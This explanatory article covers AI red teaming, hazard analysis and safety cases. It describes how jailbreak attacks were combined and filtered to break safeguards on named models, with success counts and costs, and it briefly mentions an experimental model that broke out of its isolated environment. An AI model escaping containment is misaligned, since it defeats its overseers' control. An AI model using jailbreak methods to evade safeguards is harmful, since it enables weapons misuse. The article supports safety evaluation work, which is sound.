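# Red teaming and structured risk analysis in AI safety assessment

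## What are red teaming, hazard analysis and a safety case?

Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures in a system by people or programs acting as attackers or demanding users. In AI, it usually means trying to make a chatbot or an automated assistant do something that its developer has forbidden or did not foresee. Hazard analysis is a systematic procedure for identifying the dangerous states a system could enter, their causes and the constraints that would prevent them. A red team attacks an existing system to see what goes wrong, whereas hazard analysts start from unacceptable outcomes and reason back to their possible causes, which they can do while the system is still an early design.

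A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The evidence can include red-team findings, a hazard analysis and records of how the system behaves in service, but these do not all support the same conclusions. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it takes other evidence to show that the failure is rare or that something will stop it before anyone is harmed.

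### An example: the refund assistant

Suppose an online shop plans to let an AI assistant answer customers and issue refunds. The shop's red team receives a working test copy of the assistant and tries to get refunds it is not owed, or another customer's address. Some testers play fraudsters, while others play impatient or confused customers. If a tester succeeds, the shop has a concrete failure to fix. If nobody does, the shop has a clean result, meaning that the test found no failure of the kind it looked for.

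The hazard analysts don't need a working copy of the assistant. They list outcomes the shop and its customers could not accept, such as a permanent loss of money or a leak of home addresses, and then ask what the assistant could do to cause them. For example, it could refund the same return twice. This could happen without an attacker if the warehouse updates its list of returns only overnight and an honest customer asks for a refund twice in one afternoon. The red team might happen to find the same fault, but only if its test copy had the same overnight delay.

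Whoever writes the safety case must state a claim, for instance that the assistant is acceptably safe for refunds of up to £50 in this shop, and show which evidence supports each part of it. The red team's attempts provide evidence about fraud, and the hazard analysis provides evidence about double payment if someone has acted on its findings. A reviewer would also want to know whether the tested version is the one customers are now using.

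### Loss, hazard, risk and threat

Most of this vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system will not accept, and a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around it are unfavourable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind blows towards a city. The release is the hazard because engineers can control it, whereas they cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the city stands. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback among the parts of a system, including people.

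Leveson and Thomas also do not count a state as a hazard if the system needs it to do its job. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly. In the shop example, a payment with no matching return is a hazard. A dishonest customer is instead part of the system's environment, as wind is for an aircraft. A hazard can be restated as a constraint, which here is that the assistant must not pay unless a matching return exists.

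Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes that definition from an international standard, along with a looser definition of a hazard as any potential source of harm, under which the dishonest customer would arguably count as a hazard after all. To use invented figures, if the shop handles 40,000 refunds a month, averaging £30, and one in a thousand is wrong, it should expect 40 wrong payments and a monthly loss of £1,200. A cap of £50 per refund may not change the number of mistakes, but it limits the loss from each one.

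Estimating the probability is the hard part for AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a sample entry for a language model whose biased answers harm some groups more than others. She rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", a band that covers a hundredfold range, from one in a thousand to one in ten. The entry is only an illustration. Khlaaf treats the real estimate as an open problem because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

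In security, a threat model describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists what it should specify, including what the attackers want, how many there are, how much computing power they have, and whether they can keep querying the system to look for weak points. These details affect how serious a weakness is. A weakness that lets one customer get a free pair of shoes is a nuisance, but a group with a thousand accounts could use it to ruin the shop.

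Khlaaf defines safety as protecting a system's surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. She concludes that threat modelling alone is the wrong way to study the harm an AI model does. Misuse blurs this distinction somewhat, since a person who extracts help with a weapon from a chatbot has attacked the system, but the people harmed are outside it. Khlaaf includes such cases by counting a threat as one type of hazard. Her distinction between meeting a specification and being safe is clearer. A system can do exactly what its owner specified and still be unsafe. For example, a refund assistant that settles complaints as fast as the shop asked may pay the same refund twice.

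A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning an abusive account. A system-level control is a safeguard outside the model, such as a payment limit in the accounting software or a clerk's approval for large refunds. Monitoring means watching a running system to detect and stop harmful behaviour. The shop might keep a running count of refunds per account and alert staff when the count jumps.

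### Model, product and system

People often say that "the AI" has passed a safety test without saying what was tested. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a model, a product and a system. A model is the trained neural network, a product is an application that uses the model, and a system is the product in its setting, including the staff, monitoring, users and whatever else surrounds it. Scale AI, where they work, gives the example of a university student using an educational app built on a model like the one behind ChatGPT.

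A result for the model does not carry over to the product or the system. Wang and colleagues point out that a safe model can become dangerous once a developer connects it to tools such as a payment service. The refund assistant's model may be harmless in conversation, and it can lose money only because someone has given it access to payments. Conversely, a payment cap can make an easily tricked model tolerable. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues for testing AI and ordinary software together, points out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which may well be the conventional code around the model.

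Leveson and Thomas use the word "system" more narrowly. They advise analysts to draw the boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control, and to treat everything else as environment. The shop's customers would then be outside the system, whereas Wang and colleagues include them. Either boundary can work if the analyst says which one applies.

Khlaaf's main proposal is a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. Engineers of automated vehicles define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the rain. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and Khlaaf considers its risks intractable to evaluate because it has too many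 possible uses. Her approach suits the refund assistant well but is harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for all kinds of purposes.

### Where the methods come from

Red teaming began in the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the formal term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, which used such teams to model Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

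AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" but dropped part of its meaning. Khlaaf describes a red team in cybersecurity as staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. The AI exercises she reviewed had no defender to test. People probed a language model for harmful outputs, and the developer later updated the model. She would call this stress testing. Majumdar and colleagues think that testing only what a company has already built misses the purpose of red teaming, because red teams once challenged a plan before anyone committed to it. Red teaming could therefore start as early as hazard analysis does, although it seldom seems to in current AI practice.

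In August 2023, leading companies let visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, red-team their language models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations, or about eight per user. The press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, adds that the event lasted two and a half days and set 21 challenges. Many people took part, but each had little time to test the models.

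Safety cases developed separately, in large part because of accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale in England, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* attributes the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to the fire. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Chemical disasters at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 led other hazardous industries to adopt the idea, according to *Regulatory reform*, a history by the consultancy Risktec. The offshore oil industry followed after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform. Barrell (1992), who headed the responsible regulator, reported on the draft safety-case regulations in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*.

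Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft engine is fit for service because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. They criticise AI developers for writing safety cases that begin when the model is finished. Even a well-structured safety case gives no protection if nobody has looked for the hazards, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Fuel had been leaking in the fleet since the 1970s, close to pipes at 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists among the causes of the eventual disaster an outsourced safety case of 2004–05 that produced a large amount of paperwork.

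### What "AI red teaming" now covers

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves almost everything open, including which flaws count, who should take part, what resources they should have, and what should happen to the findings. In practice, people use the term for at least three activities.

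Red teaming is open-ended probing by people. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, subject specialists had few limits on their time, while crowdworkers and conference visitors worked under time limits and tended towards whatever was easiest to break. Specialists sometimes received a version of the model without its safeguards. Their findings then show what the model can do, which may be more than a customer could get from the finished product.

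In automated red teaming, a language model writes the attacks and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, usually judges the replies. The number of attacks can be enormous, but the classifier limits which failures are detected. A classifier trained on an existing collection of offensive dialogue will recognise the kinds of offence in that collection and may miss others.

The term "red teaming" also covers fixed sets of prompts, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares the main ones. Some come from earlier campaigns. One of the exercises in Feffer and colleagues' comparison produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks, which other developers can run against their own models.

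Suppose the current version of the refund assistant resists every prompt in a fixed set of 500. The shop can rerun the set after each update to see whether anything has got worse. But it has learned little about how the assistant would handle a fraudster who changes approach after every refusal, because the prompts don't change in response to the assistant's replies. If a specialist spends a month trying to break the assistant and fails, that is better evidence on this point, though nobody can repeat the month exactly or compare it neatly with a month spent on a rival product.

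The organisers at DEF CON seem to have recognised this difficulty. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the grand prize winner, describes a later challenge in which they looked beyond one-off successes and asked for flaws missing from the model card, a short public description of what a model is supposed to do well and badly. Such a finding counts against a specific written claim, and the developer has to correct either the model or the card.

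## What does red teaming find, and what does it leave out?

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a red team can adapt to the system's replies. A tester who notices an odd reply can build the next attempt on it and find failures that nobody had listed in advance. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation. During testing, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, although nobody had intended it to. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and a test that checks whether the model has drifted from its assigned voice.

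Red teaming can also turn a suspected weakness into a demonstrated one. Engineers may disagree about whether a filter is good enough, but a record of it failing usually ends the argument. Outside testers got sexual images past the defences of one of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, and the company strengthened those defences before release. The testing produced specific requests that got through, whereas a risk assessment on paper could only have predicted that some would.

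### Microsoft's 100 products

The broadest published account of red teaming in practice comes from Microsoft. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each finding under five headings: the system, the "actor" the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets an attempt succeed, and the impact.

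The actor need not be hostile. In one case study, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond, because its replies could damage a user's mental health. Judging which replies are dangerous takes some expertise, so the team is writing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. In another case, the team looked for gender bias by asking an image generator for a secretary and a boss without giving either a gender. They generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but no tally, so readers can't tell how much bias the team found.

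In a third case, a video-processing application relied on an outdated piece of ordinary, non-AI software that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources. Testing the AI model alone would not have revealed this fault. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

The first of the paper's eight lessons is to begin with possible impacts and work backwards to the ways an adversary could cause them. The same model is a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. Another lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which usually need access to the model's inner workings that real attackers lack. Automation lets a team test for more risks, but people still have to judge replies about medicine or weapons, or replies whose meaning depends on the user's culture.

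The final lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues want developers to use repeated rounds of attack and repair to raise the cost of an attack well above what the attacker would gain. This is a sensible goal for fraud, where the gain is money, but it's harder to apply to an attacker who wants to kill people and doesn't care about profit.

The Microsoft study is strong evidence that red teams find many kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence about what they miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many operations found something serious, and they did not run a second method on the same products for comparison.

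### How OpenAI runs an outside campaign

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its own staff set the initial scope, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to do better. They draw up a threat model and, ideally, attach a question to each area, such as who might be harmed and by whom. Then they recruit testers suited to those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. The testers can widen the scope once they start.

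Developers must also choose which version of a model to give red teamers, and Ahmad and colleagues find a drawback in every option. An early version without safeguards can show the model's capabilities, but it is awkward to use and behaves differently from the product. A later version with most safeguards is closer to the product but may still lack the systems that detect abuse and ban accounts. Only the released product has all of these protections, but by then the public is already using it.

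What testers find also depends on how they reach the model and what instructions they receive. An API lets them send requests in bulk, while the ordinary chat window shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and assigns topics and a reporting format when it wants comparable results.

After the campaign, OpenAI staff decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. They also reuse good prompts as seeds for automated tests. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 generate many variations on the testers' prompts, then used the enlarged set to check that the system refused or rewrote forbidden requests. OpenAI can easily repeat these tests, but they don't adapt as a human tester would.

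### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Neither company's account lets a reader compare one developer's safeguards with another's. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tried to make such a comparison in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against four developers' flagship models for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They looked for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block.

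The team collected 67 components of known attacks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

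Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team filtered the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 others. The team then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the area. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one area. This definition excludes isolated successes, but a "universal" jailbreak may still work only in a single area, such as explosives.

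| Model and developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

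The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise made a large difference to the share of attacks that were universal, which was about 6% for the random attacks on Grok and 77% for the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

These counts are probably too low. Three automated graders scored each reply, and a success counted only if all three agreed. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies by hand, the graders had wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the harmless cases and missed 23.6% of the real ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on nine requests in ten would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. The error is less worrying for the two strong developers, because the staff ultimately labeled none of 200 replies from their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as a successful jailbreak.

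The dollar figures depend on how they are calculated. The average is what the team spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also make a stricter estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and near-copies of the same idea count for less. Changing the assumptions changes the prices but not the ranking of the models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards, apparently using the simple average, while the stricter estimate is $206. Both figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

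On one point, the announcement also goes further than the technical report, which is the safer source here. The announcement describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". But in the technical report, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology with either kind of search, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one area.

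FAR.AI concludes that if a model fails, its developer could have done better, because the attacks use known methods that other developers already defend against. It takes a pass to show only that the model withstood this set of attacks. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it expects to work better against the strongest models but which cost much more to run. It also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help a real attacker.

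Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards rather than to more capable models. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, gives supporting evidence in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Scores on capability tests correlated only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097) and accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

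The comparison also included no attacks that adapted to a model's replies, which is what makes red teaming more than a test set. Even the expert wrote all 500 attacks in advance. The expert's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed on the same combinations of weak model and subject area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. However, both sets of attacks used the same 67 components, so the expert had little opportunity to find new weak points.

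### What falls outside the test

A red team can examine only what its brief and its copy of the system allow. FAR.AI's brief covered the misuse of models for weapons and cyberattacks. A model with a perfect score in that assessment could still give worse advice to women than to men or reveal a customer's address. OpenAI's briefs are wider, but its own staff write the first drafts. A finding that no policy covers also leads to a change only if OpenAI decides it matters. This is one reason Ahmad and colleagues want somebody outside the developer to set thresholds for acceptable risk.

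Red teaming also tends to miss accidents. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by mistake than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Microsoft's testers partly make up for this by playing ordinary users, but some accidents, such as the refund assistant's double payment, depend on a coincidence that testers are unlikely to act out. Accidents can also start without a user. FAR.AI's announcement mentions a developer whose experimental model broke out of its isolated environment, and testing for misuse would not cover that.

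Other failures arise between components that each work as designed. FAR.AI sent its attacks directly to the models as chat messages and gave the models no tools, so it could not have found a fault in a payment system or a database. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite other researchers who showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The leak came from the way the services sent text to the user, not from a flaw in the models, and only a change to the transmission could stop it. A red team that attacks the whole product has some chance of finding such a leak.

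Organisational failures are harder for red teaming to find because the people involved are seldom part of the test. Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the repairs to product teams, so a good finding can still go unread. Majumdar and colleagues warn that monitoring systems with too many false alarms teach staff to ignore them, and that emergency procedures written for ordinary software may not suit an AI failure. A tester who spends a week testing the refund assistant does not learn whether the shop's night staff would respond to an alert, though a cybersecurity red team of the kind Khlaaf describes might well find out.

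Finally, Ahmad and colleagues caution that developers often update models already in use, so a finding may no longer apply and new risks may have appeared since the test. FAR.AI's results show that these changes can be uneven. Its expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, so somebody who tested only biology would have reported a clear improvement. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

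### "Security theater"

These gaps matter more if people claim that red teaming covers them, and Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that people were claiming roughly that. They accept that red teaming is useful, and even that companies may be using it well in private. But they call the habit of offering it to regulators as the answer to every possible risk security theatre, meaning a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

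They surveyed the research literature, analysed public comments sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its early language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Some organisers held a single round, while others used the first round to decide what to examine next. Most set a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, hoping that testers would explore widely, but testers who were short of time often did not.

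The reporting was just as uneven. The organisers published examples of what had gone wrong in only three of the six cases. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers but not the cost of specialists. Some secrecy was reasonable, particularly where a finding touched on national security. Still, an outsider who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its model can't tell whether the testing took an afternoon or six months.

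The six cases come from public reports and, as Feffer and colleagues point out, do not show the full range of what companies do. The cases are also old, but parts of the criticism have held up. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concede that red teaming is "not a panacea" and cite Feffer and colleagues in support.

Feffer and colleagues also ask organisers which version is under test, what would count as success, what level of risk is acceptable, who must fix the problems, and how anyone will know that the fix worked. FAR.AI answers the first two questions precisely. Its report gives the models, the dates, the attacks, the 75% threshold and the graders' error rates, which is an advance on the exercises of 2023. This precision was possible partly because FAR.AI chose a narrow question. A campaign asked to "find harmful behaviour" could not have set a threshold in the same way.

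### Red-teaming the whole system

Two proposals from 2025 would expand what red teams test. In one, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want red teams to work towards the safety of whole systems, using realistic threat models. Their approach still needs an attacker and a target, but it would include tools, monitoring and account bans in the test, and so cover many of the failures that arise between components.

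Majumdar and colleagues would keep the testing of models, which they call "micro-level", and add a "macro-level" red team that follows a system through seven stages, from first idea to retirement. At the start, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and has the people involved state what the system must never do. During design, it asks how components might interact unexpectedly and whether the planned oversight would work. Later, it checks where the training data came from, what happens when an update fails, and whether performance is declining as conditions change. Retirement also carries risks, since old records may expose private data and users may expect the replacement to behave like its predecessor.

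Lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists would join the engineers for this work. Majumdar and colleagues want a weakness in the model to prompt a review of the whole system, and a change in how people use the system to alter what the testers try on the model. They also recommend continued monitoring and a shared channel for reporting flaws, because a flaw in one model may exist in others.

The proposal by Majumdar and colleagues would cover nearly everything that current red teams leave out, including organisational failures and accidents, and the work would continue after release. But they do not report a trial of it. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Nobody has yet built the tools for mapping how faults spread between components. Microsoft's operations are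 better evidence that part of the idea is practical, since they found faults in conventional software and in the treatment of ordinary users, though mostly in products that already existed.

Much of the macro-level work is also hazard analysis, though it isn't called that. A list of things the system must never do is close to what safety engineers call a list of losses, and asking how sound components could combine to cause one of them is a way of looking for hazards. Majumdar and colleagues take their advice on feedback between the two levels from systems theory, and cite a book by Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. Microsoft's first lesson is also to work backwards from impacts, although its testers then attack the product.

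The name matters because the two kinds of work produce different things. An attack on a working system produces a demonstrated failure or a record of failed attempts. A meeting about a design produces a list of dangers and rules to prevent them, whose value depends on how thorough the participants were. Majumdar and colleagues supply good questions for such a meeting but no procedure for showing when the team has asked enough of them, which a hazard analysis is supposed to provide. A company that calls the meeting a red-team exercise may also give the list more authority than it deserves, as if the dangers had been demonstrated.

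In the shop, a macro-level red team might ask at the first design meeting what happens when the warehouse list is out of date. Somebody would propose that the assistant hold any second claim until the next morning. The shop would then have a useful rule before anyone had written any code, but no evidence that the assistant will obey it. To get that evidence, the shop needs a tester to claim the same refund twice in one afternoon.

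## How much does a clean red-team result prove?

One successful attack on the refund assistant proves that a failure is possible. After a clean result, the failure may still be possible, and the shop has learned only an upper limit on how often it happens in attempts like the ones its testers made.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, warns that a risk is not low just because nobody has identified it. It cites earlier work in which bugs often went undetected, particularly when red teams had limited access or resources. For simple tests, the chance of missing a bug can be calculated.

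### The chance of finding nothing

If tests are independent and each has the same probability p of producing a failure, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant that fails on one request in a hundred will therefore pass all of ten tests about 90% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean result. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983.

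AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. But a model that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing the whole test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this chance the probability of false certification.

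If the true failure rate were above 0.57%, the test would probably have found at least one failure. The 0.57% is not an estimate of that rate, which could be zero. Nor does it mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, since that chance also depends on what was known before the test.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on the harm. If the shop ran 520 realistic refund requests without a mistake, the result would still be compatible with about 230 wrong payments among its 40,000 monthly refunds. With a cap of £50 per refund, the shop might accept that. A developer whose chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon could not accept the same failure rate, which is one in every 174 requests.

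The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If an automated judge misses a quarter of them, roughly as FAR.AI's graders did, the limit for 520 prompts rises from 0.57% to about 0.77%.

A further assumption is that the prompts are independent, and in most test sets they are not. Many prompts share a template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts that share one. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence than the raw count suggests.

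### How far a clean result should change a reviewer's mind

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident a reviewer should be, which an upper limit doesn't show. The ratio is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way. A clean result has a ratio below 1, and a smaller ratio means stronger evidence of safety. The reviewer multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio to get the new odds.

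For the calculation, Kaur defines an "unsafe" system as one with harm rate p and a "safe" system as one with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio of n clean tests is then [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Suppose a test has 520 prompts and the unsafe rate is one in 1,000. The unsafe system would pass the whole test 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. After a clean result, a reviewer who began with a 50% probability that the system is unsafe would lower it only to about 44%. If the unsafe rate is instead one in 100, the unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A clean result is then about fourteen times less likely from the unsafe system than from the safer one, and the same reviewer would drop from 50% to about 7%.

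The same clean red-team result can therefore be strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one. The table shows how many independent prompts, all with clean results, a developer would need at each harm rate.

| What the developer wants from a clean result | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
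| Keep the chance of passing an unsafe system below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row matters depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who starts undecided, and who thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the last row.

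Kaur compared these numbers with eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every entry in the first column. At a rate of one in 1,000, it is enough only to halve the odds, and for rarer harms it is too few to do even that.

More prompts would help up to a point. Kaur assumes a practical ceiling of 100,000 independent trials, at which a clean result could not even halve the odds for a harm rarer than about one in 70,000. For harms that rare, developers should stop enlarging the test set and look for other kinds of evidence. The ceiling is debatable because a company with automated tests could run more prompts, though writing a million that are not variations on one another would be much harder.

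Kaur also concludes that, for common harms, a clean result outweighs a single observed failure, which is easy to misread. With 520 prompts, this holds arithmetically once the unsafe rate exceeds about one in 750. But above about one in 375, as Kaur acknowledges, a single failure is itself evidence of safety, because an unsafe system should have failed more often. Both results are then evidence of safety, and the clean result is just stronger evidence.

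The comparison also concerns only how often a system fails. Even a very long run of tests without a failure provides barely any evidence about whether the system can produce a particular harmful output at all. By contrast, if a reproduced failure has a 5% chance of being a false alarm, it multiplies by 20 the odds that the system can produce that output.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A company could have good evidence that its new model fails less than once in 100 requests and still be unable to show that it is safer than the old one.

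### When a whole campaign is one trial

So far this section has assumed that the prompts are fixed in advance. In an adaptive campaign, the tester bases each message on the last reply, so a hundred messages are not independent and count as one trial. A second trial requires a different tester, who starts again without seeing the first tester's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting each message as a separate trial.

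If each expert campaign counts as one trial, a clean result seems to prove almost nothing. After one clean campaign (n = 1), the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed. After five, the limit is still 45%. A clean campaign is valuable evidence only if the developer knows how good the testers are.

Kaur therefore replaces the harm rate with two success rates, the probability that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe system (q₁) and the probability that it finds harm in a safe one (q₀). The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

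Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Evidence that halves the odds is worth one bit, so this clean result is worth 3.17 bits. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with an unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

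Suppose another team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems, but against 85% of safe ones. Its clean campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.15 and provides only 0.58 bits of evidence. The teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe systems, yet a clean result from the first team provides more than five times as much evidence. If a team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its clean results would provide no evidence of safety.

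A red team could often "succeed" against a safe system, because an automated judge may mark harmless replies as harmful, or the team may make so many attempts that even a good system fails once.

To measure q₁, a developer has to try the procedure on a system it already knows is unsafe, which scientists call a positive control. The shop's engineers could build a weakness into one copy of the refund assistant and give that copy to the testers without telling them about it. If most of the testers missed the weakness, their clean report on the real assistant would mean little. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them. FAR.AI's clean results for two models are easier to interpret than most, because the same attacks broke two other developers' models.

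Measuring q₀ is harder still, because it requires a system already known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀ instead, which errs towards understating the strength of the evidence.

None of the success rates in these examples comes from a real red team. Kaur chose 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 to illustrate the formula. The harm rates in the table are also assumptions, and few estimates for leading models have been published. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. The mathematics is standard, as Kaur says, and can be checked with a calculator, but real tests may not meet the conditions the formulas assume.

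### Whether the tests resemble real use

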